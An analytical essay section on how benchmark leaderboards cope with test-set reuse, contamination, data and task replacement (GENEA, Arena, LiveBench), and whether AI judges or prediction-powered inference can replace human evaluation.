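### Whether rankings have gone wrong in practice

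The last premise, that overfitting changes the order of systems, has the least support from experiments. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a smaller one, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models scored significantly lower on the new photographs but ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. Overfitting should have made the gains smaller on the new test, since the newest models had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old one. The researchers concluded that scores fell because the new photographs were slightly harder.

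*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. During a competition, Kaggle shows scores on one part of the test data and keeps those on another part secret until the end. If competitors had overfitted, their public scores would have been better than their secret ones. Differences among the best submissions were usually small, often less than one percentage point of accuracy.

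There are several explanations for this. Developers may respond only to clear improvements, which Blum and Hardt note would in effect be applying the Ladder to themselves. Competing models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them offer far fewer chances of a lucky fit than a hundred unrelated models would. This is the explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), overfitting is also harder when each item has many possible answers. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one when there are only two options, but reveals little when there are a thousand. This should protect gesture benchmarks too, because a team that learns it lost on a clip doesn't learn what movement would have won.

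The exceptions Roelofs and colleagues found are more worrying for a small human study. One competition with a substantial gap had only 90 public test items. Another had about 4,000, but they came from recordings of just seven people. GENEA's 108 clips of about 25 speakers are more like these two test sets than like ImageNet's 50,000 images.

Most of this reassurance also comes from leaderboards with one score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the protection can disappear when a leaderboard reports several criteria that readers may weight as they like. A submission that is useless under one weighting can be a new leader under another, so developers get informative feedback far more often. With a fixed number of criteria, the test data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows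 with that logarithm, the data needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For 10,000 submissions, ignoring constants, the data needed is about 9 in the first case and 100 in the second.

They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. Each entry was a simple program that used a random rule to send each question to one of two existing models, and a final entry combined the rules that had done well. When the leaderboard showed the task-by-task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, in 95 per cent of trials the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49 per cent of trials. On HELM Lite, one of the four benchmarks, the figures were 99 per cent and less than 1 per cent.

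These attacks used thousands of submissions made only to exploit the leaderboard, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. Still, the results weaken the argument that today's many-sided leaderboards must be safe because ImageNet was.

OpenAI found two faults in SWE-bench Verified: the models had seen the answers, and many of the tests were wrong. These findings are sometimes a reason to doubt the older studies, but those studies examined a different fault, which comes from choosing systems by their scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve a task they had seen in training, but it didn't rank the models again on unseen tasks. Their order could still be right if all the leading models had seen about the same tasks. OpenAI had little to gain from the finding, since its own model was among the contaminated ones. The research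 group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

There is good evidence that ordinary competition leaves the ranking mostly intact on large test sets with a single score. Nobody has repeated a gesture ranking on new clips, so there is no comparable evidence for small test sets judged by people.

### When people are the judges

Human evaluation is expensive, so teams rarely get feedback, and this limits overfitting. A Kaggle competition on recognising spoken words received 24,263 submissions scored on 3,171 public items, or more than seven submissions per item. Even so, the top entries' public scores differed from their scores on the secret items by only about a point. GENEA has evaluated seven models on 108 clips, or about one model for every 15 clips, and each team has waited weeks for a single result. At that rate, GENEA's small test set matters much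 less than it would on Kaggle.

Published votes could remove this protection. Nagy and colleagues hope that researchers will use the votes GENEA releases to train programs that predict human ratings. Interactive Social Avatars, the workshop behind the 2026 GENEA Challenge, lists the same goal among its expected benefits. With such a program, a team could score thousands of versions of its model on the public BEAT2 test recordings overnight, without GENEA's involvement.

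A team that tuned its model against a program trained to predict human votes would gain less on the GENEA leaderboard than its private scores suggested. A predictor trained on votes about a handful of systems will make mistakes, and a model tuned against it will learn to exploit them. GENEA would then show the results to new people, who don't share the predictor's mistakes. An automatically scored benchmark lacks this safeguard because developers may be tuning against the same program that ranks them.

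Some of the benefit of tuning a model to the votes would remain in a new human study. If the team has learned from the votes that viewers dislike jerky wrists, its model has improved and deserves a better rating. But the model would also keep any advantage it gained because viewers happened to like broad gestures in these particular 108 clips, even though broad gestures might not help in other clips. Only a study with new clips could distinguish that advantage from a real improvement.

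Arena has released much more data that developers can use for training. One 2025 dataset contains 140,000 conversations, according to LMArena. Training on Arena data has made a model better at answering Arena-like prompts.

### What GENEA publishes and what it hides

GENEA's documents differ on what to keep secret. Under the 2024 proposal, GENEA would publish the clip times, but according to its website it would keep them private. The 2026 challenge uses a private test set. Each kind of secrecy prevents a different kind of cheating and has a different drawback for outsiders.

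| Material withheld | What this prevents | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Test recordings | Training on them, by accident or on purpose | The chance to run their own models on the benchmark |
| Clip times | Polishing only the seconds that people will see | Exact repetition of the clip selection |
| Submitted motion and videos | Working out the clip times, copying popular gestures | Comparison with models whose code is unavailable |
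| Votes | Training a program to predict the judges | An independent check of the ratings |

The website's policy is the weakest combination for a benchmark that reuses its clips, because GENEA would withhold the times but publish the videos, from which anyone can recover those times. Publishing the times too would do little extra harm after the first round, and it would save honest researchers from having to reconstruct them.

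A private test set, as in the 2026 challenge, gives more protection because nobody can train on recordings that the organisers haven't released. BEAT2's test recordings are on the internet, so a company that gathers motion data in bulk could train on them without noticing. Organisers who keep a test set private still have to hand over the speech eventually, because a gesture model needs it as input. If the challenge entries become a ranking on the leaderboard, later entrants will need the same speech, and more people will have it with each entry unless the maintainers run the models themselves.

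When maintainers publish test data matters more than whether they publish it. They could keep the clips and recordings private until the votes are in, then publish everything, provided they can afford new clips for the next round. For files that must stay public, OpenAI recommends passwords and canary strings, unique pieces of text that developers can search for to remove test material from their training data. These precautions take almost no effort and would prevent accidental contamination at GENEA, but they would not stop someone determined to cheat.

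### How new Arena's prompts are

Arena avoids this dilemma if its visitors keep asking new questions. It has put the share of new prompts at around 80 per cent, but the main result of its own study is slightly lower. That study, LMArena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. A program turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with earlier prompts. A prompt counted as a duplicate if its similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. The researchers chose this threshold by reading examples.

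About 75 per cent of each day's prompts had no close match on any previous day, and the share settled between 70 and 80 per cent. A different count, which included matches from the same day but left out repeats by the same user, found that 80 per cent of prompts were unique. With those repeats included, the figure fell to 65 per cent, because visitors often put one question to several pairs of models in a row.

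The method catches reworded questions as well as exact copies, which is why its 25 per cent of repeats is so much higher than the 7.3 per cent that Singh and colleagues found when they counted word-for-word repeats from one month to the next. But it can miss earlier repeats, because the comparison starts in May 2024, a year after Arena opened. A prompt that visitors had often used in 2023 would have counted as new the first time it appeared in the sample.

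When a new model appears, many visitors try the same well-known puzzles on it, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Freshness fell sharply in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. Developers can prepare for these puzzles, which are most common just as a new model is getting its first rating. Arena's limit on copies of common prompts reduces the effect.

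A repeated prompt is familiar to a developer only if that developer has seen an earlier copy. A company that received a fifth of all past prompts would have a one-in-five chance of having seen a question asked only once before, but it would almost certainly have seen the strawberry puzzle, which many visitors have asked. For most developers, the share of familiar prompts is therefore probably below 25 per cent, unless they also train on the conversations that Arena publishes.

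The study supports the claim that most of Arena's prompts in 2024 were new and that developers therefore could not have memorised good answers to them. It gives no figure for 2026, when the site has far more visitors and more kinds of task. A new prompt can also be a familiar kind of request. Someone who asks for a poem about a lighthouse may be the first to do so, but a model trained on thousands of earlier requests for poems will have learned what sort of poem Arena's visitors tend to vote for.

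## Replacing test data and tasks without losing comparability

When maintainers replace stale test data, the old and new scores come from different tests. If a model scores lower on the new data, readers can't tell from the two scores whether the data is harder or the competing models are better. Maintainers handle this in several ways, which differ mainly in how they treat the old systems.

| Method | Scores that stay comparable | What an old system needs to stay in the current ranking |
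|---|---|---|
| Replace a share of the items at regular intervals | All systems in the current table | Someone to run it on the new items |
| Give every entrant new data each year | Entries from the same year | A team that enters it again |
| Use the prompts that visitors bring | Systems that visitors are still judging | A developer who keeps it online |
| Open a second leaderboard on a new dataset | Systems on the same leaderboard | New output for the new dataset |
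| Number each version and freeze its scores | Systems tested on the same version | A new test on the latest version |

### Replacing a sixth of the questions at a time

LiveBench tests language models on mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, using questions with known answers that a program can check. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, planned to replace an average of one-sixth of the questions every month and keep the new ones private for the first month. They mainly replace the oldest tasks and those on which models currently score highest. Because they favour old tasks, they expected to renew the whole test in roughly six months, whereas random replacement would leave about a third of the original questions after six updates. The first two updates were smaller than planned. One added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the other replaced 132.

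Every model on the leaderboard has to answer the new questions. To keep this affordable, White and colleagues limit the list to the 40 to 50 best or most popular models and budget for 200 questions a month. This produces at most 10,000 answers a month, which cost little to score by program. Human judges would cost up to about $7,500 a month at GENIE's rate of about $0.75 for a short output.

Comparisons within one month's table are fair because every model has answered the same questions, but comparing scores across months is harder. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent on the easiest sixth of the test and 54 per cent on the rest, for an overall score of 60. If the maintainers replace the easiest sixth with questions on which it gets 48 per cent, its overall score falls to 53, although the model hasn't changed. White and colleagues loosely aim for the top models to succeed on 30 to 70 per cent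 of each task, so the top score could stay at 65 for two years even if models improved a great deal.

An update can also reverse the order of two models. One of Oh's tests of public benchmarks treats a lead as fragile if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer would reverse it. LiveBench plans to replace almost a fifth of its content in a month. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, leads failed Oh's tests most often among the ten best models, which readers look at most closely. But the removal test looks for the tasks whose removal would shrink a lead the most, so a routine update would reverse fewer leads.

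### New data for everyone each year

In a shared task at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, every team translates the same new texts and people judge the translations. The organisers don't have to keep old systems running, but a higher average score than last year's may come from easier texts or more lenient judges.

The early GENEA Challenges had the same difficulty. According to *The GENEA Challenge 2022* (2022), the second challenge kept the first's basic task of generating movement from speech but changed the dataset and refined the evaluation. Even a team that entered the same method both times could not have told from its scores whether it had improved.

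The 2022 recordings showed pairs of people in conversation, but the organisers asked only for one speaker's movement, without reference to the partner. In 2023 they added the partner to the task and kept the same collection of recordings. Changing the data and the task in different years makes a surprising result easier to explain, because fewer things could have caused it.

Organisers can link results from two years by entering the same trained system in both. If they instead retrain an old baseline on the new data, the same training recipe produces a different model, which may perform better or worse because the data changed.

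### Keeping a version fixed

Versioning avoids false comparisons by ruling out comparisons between scores from different versions of a test. The maintainers number each version, keep its scores as a permanent record and start an empty table for the next. An old system keeps its place in the old table even if nobody can run it any more. But the first entrants on a new version have few others to be compared with, so maintainers have good reason to make each version last.

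A private test set lasts longer. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests language models on grammar and translation in 30 languages. It keeps its test items secret and publishes only examples, but still adds results to a public leaderboard. AI judges score the translations, and the researchers checked those judges against three professional linguists. The researchers want to see whether models are catching up in languages with little text online. New items could distort that measurement, because the new Finnish sentences might be harder than the old ones and the new Fijian sentences easier.

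M-GATE's grammar test also shows how a new version can be unfair to existing systems. Linguists wrote sentences that depend on rules English doesn't have, and the researchers kept those that fooled at least two models on a fixed panel. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. Two panel members, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o, were among the lowest scorers. Qwen 3-235B came last with −0.34, far worse than guessing. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the selection, which favoured mistakes that many models share.

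The same thing would happen if a gesture leaderboard filled its next version with clips on which the current leaders look worst. Those leaders would drop in the ranking, and next year's models would appear to have overtaken them. LiveBench has a milder form of this problem because it removes the tasks that current models score highest on. GENEA avoided it on BEAT2 by choosing its clips without looking at any model's output.

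### From single replies to agent sessions

On Arena, visitors renew the test by writing new prompts. Both models in a battle answer the same prompt, so a week of harder prompts affects both. New models can be compared with older ones as long as developers keep the older models running and Arena keeps including them in battles.

In 2026, Arena changed the task as well as the prompts. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), Agent Mode opened on 4 June. In this mode, a model works through a job in several steps, such as running commands and producing files, instead of writing one reply. For the accompanying leaderboard, as well as counting votes, Arena measures what happens during the session, including whether the user downloads a file, expresses disapproval or tries again, and how well the model responds to corrections.

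These outcomes reflect usefulness more directly than a preference between two texts, but they are harder to interpret. A user may download a file just to find out what is wrong with it. Sessions also differ in difficulty, so a model that is given harder jobs will collect more retries than an equally good model unless Arena corrects for the difference. The jobs also change as Arena adds features. Users could connect GitHub repositories from August, and their email and calendars from late October, so a session in November can involve work that was impossible in June.

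Arena has already redefined two of the measures. Until 30 September, its steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. Suppose model A makes 10 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 8 of them when corrected, while model B makes 2 and fixes 1. On the old measure, A would score 80 per cent and B 50. Arena now counts every turn that it can judge. On a simple count of turns without a mistake, B leads 98 to 90. Arena's actual formula also gives extra weight to repeated corrections, but it has the same kind of effect.

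On 12 October, Arena also replaced a score for how quickly models recover from failed commands with one for how rarely their commands fail, and many models moved. Arena renamed this measure from "Bash Recovery" to "Bash Reliability", so readers can tell that the two scores measure different things. It did not rename Steerability, so someone comparing that measure's August and October scores could easily miss the change.

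Arena promised to publish earlier scores recalculated under both new definitions, which it can do because it has records of the sessions. Human votes can't be recalculated this way because each one answers a specific question. If a participant chose the more realistic of two videos in 2025, the maintainers can't turn that choice into a judgment about something else. They could run a new study in which new people judge the old videos.

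New kinds of votes are easier to handle when maintainers label them. Since 26 October, Arena has counted image comparisons from agent sessions in its ordinary image rankings, and readers can filter for them to see whether a model's results differ between these votes and the rest.

### GENEA moves to Seamless Interaction

GENEA is adding a new dataset and new tasks while keeping its old leaderboard open. In 2025, it chose BEAT2 because it was the largest public collection of motion-captured gestures, had varied speakers, and used a common file format. Meta then released Seamless Interaction, which is almost 70 times as large. The table combines a comparison from *DuoFlow* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) with the plans for the 2026 GENEA Challenge.

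| | BEAT2 leaderboard | 2026 challenge on Seamless Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the dataset | 60 hours | 4,065 hours |
| People recorded | 30 | 4,284 |
| Body format | SMPL-X | SMPL-H |
| Test recordings | Public | Private |
| Realism | Yes | Yes |
| Fit to speech | Yes | Yes |
| Fit to one spoken word | No | Optional |
| Response to a conversation partner | No | Optional |

Participants in the BEAT2 studies mostly used rhythm to judge whether gestures fit the speech. But a small flick of the hand on the word "enormous" can be well timed without suiting the word. To address this weakness, the call for participation (Yoon, 2026) describes a test of whether movement suits a specific spoken word, using a part of the dataset in which people played a gesture game. The results may not carry over to ordinary talk, since players have a reason to gesture more clearly than usual.

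The partner task returns from the 2023 challenge and requires recordings of both people, which Seamless Interaction supplies. Both new tasks are optional, so teams that expect to do badly can stay out, and the average over the remaining entries could then overstate the field's performance.

For the two core tasks, the organisers planned to build on the methods of the earlier challenges and the BEAT2 leaderboard. Their results paper, which Dong and colleagues cite, appeared in August 2026. Its title calls the study a "disentangled evaluation", their term for judging realism and fit to speech separately. According to Yoon's call, the entries would also go on a new Seamless Interaction leaderboard, alongside the BEAT2 one.

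The core tasks therefore test much the same abilities as before, but the ratings start again. Both leaderboards include motion capture, but it can't link them because the recordings are of different people. A model that wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with BEAT2's actors isn't necessarily as good as one that wins 45 per cent against the people in Seamless Interaction. If the new recordings contained more tracking errors, for example, a model could win more often against them without moving any better.

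GENEA's stored motion files don't help either. ConvoFusion's files contain gestures for sentences in BEAT2, but not for the new speech. Its team would have to run the model again, and would probably also have to retrain it on the new data and convert its output to another format. The conversion is manageable, since Dong and colleagues put clips from both datasets into the BEAT2 format to train their model.

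Dong and colleagues' training collection also shows why it will become harder to keep the BEAT2 leaderboard sound. It contains 17,907 clips from BEAT2, each 12.9 seconds long, for a total of about 64 hours. That is slightly more than the size usually given for the whole dataset, so the collection probably includes recordings that GENEA uses for testing. They made their own division into training and test clips and had no obligation to follow GENEA's, but a gesture team that trained on this collection could break GENEA's rules without noticing.

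### When the makers of the data also compete

The researchers who collected the Seamless Interaction dataset also built the Seamless model, which equalled motion capture on BEAT2. If they enter the model on the new leaderboard, they will compete on their own data.

They may have an advantage because they know the faults of the recordings better than anyone and could train on the data before other people had it. They may also have had access to the private test recordings, if those come from the same collection. Meta is also involved in the Interactive Social Avatars workshop, the event around the challenge. One of the workshop's seven organisers works at Meta, and its contact address is there. The challenge has its own committee of eight, though, and the call lists none of them as a Meta employee.

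The model had no such advantage on BEAT2, where Nagy and colleagues tested it without any training on that dataset. Its result there is therefore stronger evidence of its quality than a win on Seamless Interaction would be.

The maintainers could require dataset makers to declare whether they had seen the test recordings, and mark the entries of those who had in the table. This would be better than excluding dataset makers, who often build the first strong model for their data. For example, the paper that introduced BEAT2 also presented a gesture model, EMAGE. The most reliable safeguard would be test recordings made by someone else after the entrants had finished training.

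### Re-judging ten old systems

Suppose a gesture leaderboard has ten old systems and a new set of clips, and the maintainers want 100 votes for each pair of systems they compare. Comparing all ten with one another takes 45 pairs, or 4,500 votes, while comparing only three anchors takes 3 pairs, or 300 votes. A new entrant adds ten pairs in the first case and three in the second. The table includes that entrant and uses GENEA's rate of £0.21 a vote.

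| Design | Pairs | Votes | Participants' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 systems, every pair | 55 | 5,500 | £1,155 |
| All 11 systems, each against four others | 22 | 2,200 | £462 |
| Three anchors and the new system | 6 | 600 | £126 |

The cheapest design is less precise. If all the systems are about equally good, the gap between the newcomer and an anchor has a margin of error of about ±48 points, compared with ±29 when people judge every pair. The saving is smaller for fit to speech. At GENEA's usual 1,100 votes per system, re-judging all 11 systems would take 12,100 votes and cost about £2,540, while judging only the anchors and the newcomer would take 4,400 votes and cost £924.

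A more serious problem is that seven old systems get no votes on the new clips, so the maintainers have to assume that these systems' ratings relative to the anchors would have stayed the same. Suppose one of them, system F, has an old rating of 1,030, and the newcomer gets 1,010 on the scale the anchors provide. F is then 20 points ahead in the table. But F was trained on gestures by expressive actors, and the new clips show ordinary conversations. If people had judged F on these clips, it would have got 960, which is 50 points behind the newcomer.

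Maintainers can check whether the gaps between the anchors have stayed the same, but with 600 votes this check would miss shifts of 30 or 40 points, and it works only for systems that resemble the anchors. Maintainers should therefore choose three anchors that differ, for instance in training data and in whether they do better at realism or at matching speech. They should also mark the other seven ratings as carried over, so that readers know no one has tested those systems on the current data.

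Re-judging every system is possible only if every system still runs. Research code stops working as the software around it changes, students leave, and companies withdraw old chatbots. The systems that drop out will tend to be older and weaker, and losing them can distort the published ratings of those that remain. Suppose a leaderboard of ten systems keeps its average rating at 1,000, and four systems that average 850 drop out. The remaining six average 1,100, so the software lowers each rating by 100 points to restore the average, although none of these systems has changed.

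Maintainers can reduce these losses by asking for a working copy of each model on entry, as the REACT challenge does.

GENEA can also compare new models with old systems that no longer run, because it has those systems' motion files for the BEAT2 clips. A new model only has to generate gestures for the same clips, and participants can then compare the results. This is a strong reason to keep the older BEAT2 leaderboard open after the new one has started. The comparison would be safer if GENEA had kept some of the original clips private, because a new model may have trained on the public ones. Arena can't do the same with its live prompts, but it could show people an old model's stored replies beside a new model's replies to the same prompts.

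### When nothing of the original remains

If a gesture leaderboard opened in 2025 and replaced a fifth of its clips every year, none of the original clips would be left by 2030. By then, it might also have new participants, no systems from 2025, and a test of how well a character responds to its partner instead of a test of realism. If each round included anchors, an unbroken chain of comparisons would still connect it to the first round. Whether it would be the same benchmark depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

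Saying that a 2030 system is 100 points better than a 2025 system requires a continuous scale. The chain of yearly links formally provides one, but errors build up along it. If each of the five links has a margin of error of 48 points and the errors are independent, the margin over the whole period is about 107 points, so a 100-point lead could be due to chance. More votes would narrow the margin, but they wouldn't remove a bias that pushed the ratings in the same direction every year.

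Researchers can say that gesture models have become more realistic only if the test measured realism throughout. If some votes were about realism and others about responsiveness, a chain of comparisons linking old and new models is misleading, because the software will fit one set of ratings to both and the ratings won't show where the meaning changed. Scores can also become incomparable while the basic task stays the same, as happened between the GENEA Challenges of 2020 and 2022. Researchers could still ask whether the field had the same weaknesses, but not how many points it had gained.

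The abilities worth testing may also change. Dong and colleagues' DuoFlow generates speech and matching gestures together from written instructions. GENEA gives every system the same recorded speech, so its task does not suit models that generate their own. If most developers moved to such models, a leaderboard that kept its original task for continuity would rank systems that few people used.

When a benchmark replaces its data or tasks, its maintainers, their rules and their public record carry over most easily. Arena's agent and chat rankings measure different things on different scales, but the same company runs both. Readers can use the company's history to judge how it is likely to treat developers and correct mistakes. That history gives them reason to trust or distrust the next ranking, but they can't use it to convert a score on one test into a score on another.

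Readers would have much less to work out if maintainers stated, with each change, what has stayed the same. For GENEA's new leaderboard, they would only need to say that the organisers and the two core questions are the same but the scale is new.

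## Whether automatic scoring can replace repeated human studies

If a program could predict how people would judge a system, the maintainers of a living benchmark wouldn't have to recruit participants, pay for votes or wait for results. Whenever they changed the test data, the program could score every old system that still ran, and it would apply the same standards in 2030 as in 2025.

Programs can also make far more comparisons than most maintainers could pay people for. For *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues had five AI models compare 22 chatbots in every possible pairing on 750 prompts. This took 866,250 judgments, which would have cost about £180,000 at GENEA's rate of pay. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) describes an image-generation benchmark with no human judges. Software keeps writing new prompts, compares the images in pairs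 and updates the ranking. Even so, the paper says the benchmark isn't meant to replace human judgment.

Automatic scoring applies the same standards over time only if the AI judge stays the same. A company can update or withdraw a commercial model, so benchmark maintainers are safer using a model whose weights they can store. *JudgeArena* (2026), an open-source toolkit for scoring chatbots with AI judges, includes settings for open models that matched or beat closed ones in its tests. Even with a fixed judge, the scores are useful only if they agree with people's judgments.

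### Metrics for gestures

The organisers of the GENEA Challenge 2022 compared five metrics with participants' ratings of how human-like the motion looked. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 0 for unrelated rankings. The metrics measure how far a system's motion is from real motion, so a metric that agreed perfectly with the ratings would have a tau of −1. The table gives the results from *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge*.

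| Metric | What it compares with real motion | Full-body systems | Upper-body systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average jerk | How abruptly acceleration changes | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Average acceleration | How quickly speed changes | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| Speed histograms | How often joints move at each speed | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Canonical correlation | How closely poses follow the real speaker's | −0.36 | 0.11 |
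| Fréchet Gesture Distance | The overall distribution of movements | −0.49 | −0.51 |

Only the Fréchet Gesture Distance (FGD) matched human ratings better than chance could readily explain, and only narrowly in the full-body group. One of the systems that people rated lowest had some of the best scores for jerk, acceleration and speed.

The neural network behind the FGD turns each piece of motion into a list of numbers. A program then finds the average of these lists and how much they vary, once for real motion and once for a system's output. The distance is

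FGD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^(1/2))

where μ is the average, Σ describes the variation, and r and g stand for real and generated motion. If the network produced only one number per piece, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Real motion with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated motion with 4 and 1, would be at a distance of 1 + 1 = 2. A system therefore gets a good score if its movements are, as a whole, about as large, fast and varied as real ones.

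A tau of about −0.5 means that the metric and the participants agreed on the order of roughly three pairs in four. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the organisers included motion capture in the ranking, and its distance from itself is zero by definition. Among the nine synthetic full-body systems, the published scores match the participants' order for 25 of the 36 pairs and reverse it for 10, with one tie in the human ratings, which gives a tau of about −0.42.

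The FGD also can't measure how well gestures fit the speech. Shuffling a system's clips so that each accompanied the wrong sentence would not change the distance. The FGD therefore can't replace GENEA's mismatching study, the one that still separates most of the leading models.

Newer metrics have not solved this problem. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* compared 13 metrics with ratings from 101 people, using 60 clips from four models. Beat consistency, a common measure of whether gestures coincide with the rhythm of speech, correlated negatively with all five human ratings, including the one for timing. Coverage, a metric that does not use the speech, best predicted the timing ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73 (Spearman's correlation usually gives higher values than Kendall's tau). Perhaps models that produce better-looking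 motion also time their gestures better. But if better-looking motion itself raised the timing ratings, Coverage agrees with a flawed human measure.

### Language models as judges

The simplest way to score chatbots automatically is to measure how closely their answers resemble ones that experts have approved. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) finds that such similarity scores explain less than 2 per cent of the variation in human judgments. A language model used as a judge can do better because it reads the prompt and both replies before choosing one, much as an Arena visitor does.

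To save money, maintainers often compare every chatbot with one reference model instead of with every other chatbot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of their 22 models as the reference and compared the resulting rankings with Arena's. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau averaged 0.48, which means the rankings put about 171 of the 231 pairs of models in the same order as Arena's. Tau ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the reference model, and the lowest value across all five judges was 0.20.

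o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst reference for DeepSeek-V3. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those results give little information about how the others compare. As with anchor systems, a mid-quality model works better.

Comparing every pair of models hardly improved agreement with human rankings. The tau with the human ranking was 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3 and ranged from 0.33 to 0.51 across the five judges. DeepSeek-V3 often disagreed with people but was consistent with itself, as its rankings from single reference models had an average tau of 0.90 with its own all-pairs ranking.

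Some of that disagreement may come from the prompts, since the judges saw a fixed set of mostly difficult ones and Arena's voters wrote their own. The judges were also open models from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much stronger. The smallest of the five agreed least with people, so better models may reduce some of the disagreement. But a judge that gets better at finding errors could also disagree more with voters who overlook them. The judge may then be the better guide if the benchmark is supposed to measure correctness, but the votes remain the standard if it is supposed to measure what people prefer.

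Other recent studies report closer agreement. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), people and an AI judge scored the reasoning behind 170 forecasts on a five-point scale. Their scores differed by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94 per cent were within one point of each other. These figures can overstate agreement, because two judges who mostly give threes and fours will nearly always be within a point of each other, even if they disagree about which forecast is better reasoned.

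Judges may also do better when they can use what they are judging. *LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI-built websites with three AI agents. One installs the site, one reads its code and one clicks through it in a browser. The paper reports strong agreement between the agents and human experts. This approach suits websites because an agent can test whether a button works, but there is no comparable test for a gesture.

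### Screening entries before people see them

GENEA's maintainers have proposed a mixed design that uses automatic metrics to reject weak systems before the human study. In 2022, dropping the three full-body systems with the worst FGD would have removed two of the three that people rated lowest, but also the one they rated second-best of the nine. In the upper-body group, one system had an FGD of 194 when no other exceeded 29, but people ranked it fourth of ten.

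*Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* suggests that the FGD could be useful during development, when a team needs quick feedback and an error does little harm. Maintainers could also use it to choose well-matched first opponents for a new system. The risk would be similarly small, because a poor match would be evident from the first votes.

### Training a predictor on old votes

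Maintainers can also train a program on the votes they have collected to predict new ones. The 2026 gesture study did this by combining its 13 metrics in a formula for each human rating. It fitted each formula to 59 of the 60 clips, predicted the rating of the remaining clip, and repeated this for every clip. The predictions had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the real ratings, up to 0.08 higher than the best single metric.

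This test was easier than scoring a leaderboard, which requires predictions for models that are new to the program. When the program predicted a clip's rating, its data already included 14 other clips from the same model and three other models' gestures for the same speech. The researchers describe the formulas as proxies for human judgment, not substitutes for it.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case on chatbots in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*. Their method learns how each AI judge differs from people by using old models that both have compared. Suppose a judge exaggerates differences by half, so that a 100-point lead in human ratings becomes 150, and also adds 30 points for a long answer. If it puts a new, long-winded model 180 points above an old one that writes briefly, the method subtracts 30 and divides by 1.5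 to estimate a lead of 100 points in human ratings.

Researchers hid the human votes on each of 20 Arena models in turn and estimated that model's position from the verdicts of seven AI judges. On average, the estimate was 0.55 places from the model's position in the human ranking. This is the strongest result here for automatic scoring, but it depends on 23,284 human votes, nearly all of them on the other models. The typical error in the scores was about 32 points on Arena's scale, which could span many places on a crowded leaderboard.

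The method was also overconfident. Its 95 per cent intervals should have contained the human score for about 19 of the 20 models but did so for only 14. Part of the shortfall may come from uncertainty in the human scores, which the intervals don't account for. Zhou and colleagues also prove that additional AI verdicts can't remove the uncertainty from a limited number of human votes.

### Correcting many automatic scores with a few human ones

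A third design collects human votes on the new system, but only on a small random sample of its outputs. People's verdicts on that sample show how far the automatic judge is off, and the maintainers correct all its other verdicts by the same amount. This technique, called prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. For a win rate, the estimate is

average judge verdict on the unrated prompts + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the rated prompts

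where a verdict is 1 if the new model wins and 0 if it loses.

Suppose an automatic judge compares a new chatbot with an old one on 10,000 prompts and picks the new one 62 per cent of the time. On another 400 prompts, the judge picks the new chatbot 61 per cent of the time and people pick it 54 per cent of the time. The correction is 54 − 61 = −7 points, so the estimated human win rate is 62 − 7 = 55 per cent.

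The 400 human votes alone would have given 54 per cent, with a margin of error of 4.9 points. Whether the judge reduces that margin depends on how often its verdicts differ from people's on individual prompts. The average gap of 7 points doesn't show how often that happens, because differences in opposite directions cancel out.

| Prompts on which judge and people disagree | Margin with the full correction | Margin with the best weight on the judge |
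|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 20% | 4.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 30% | 5.4 points | 4.5 points |

With disagreement on 30 per cent of prompts, the full correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. The method in the last column avoids this by multiplying every judge verdict in the formula by a weight between 0 and 1, which is smaller for a worse judge. The 400 votes are then as informative as about 1,060 votes without a judge when disagreement is 10 per cent, but only about 470 when it is 30 per cent.

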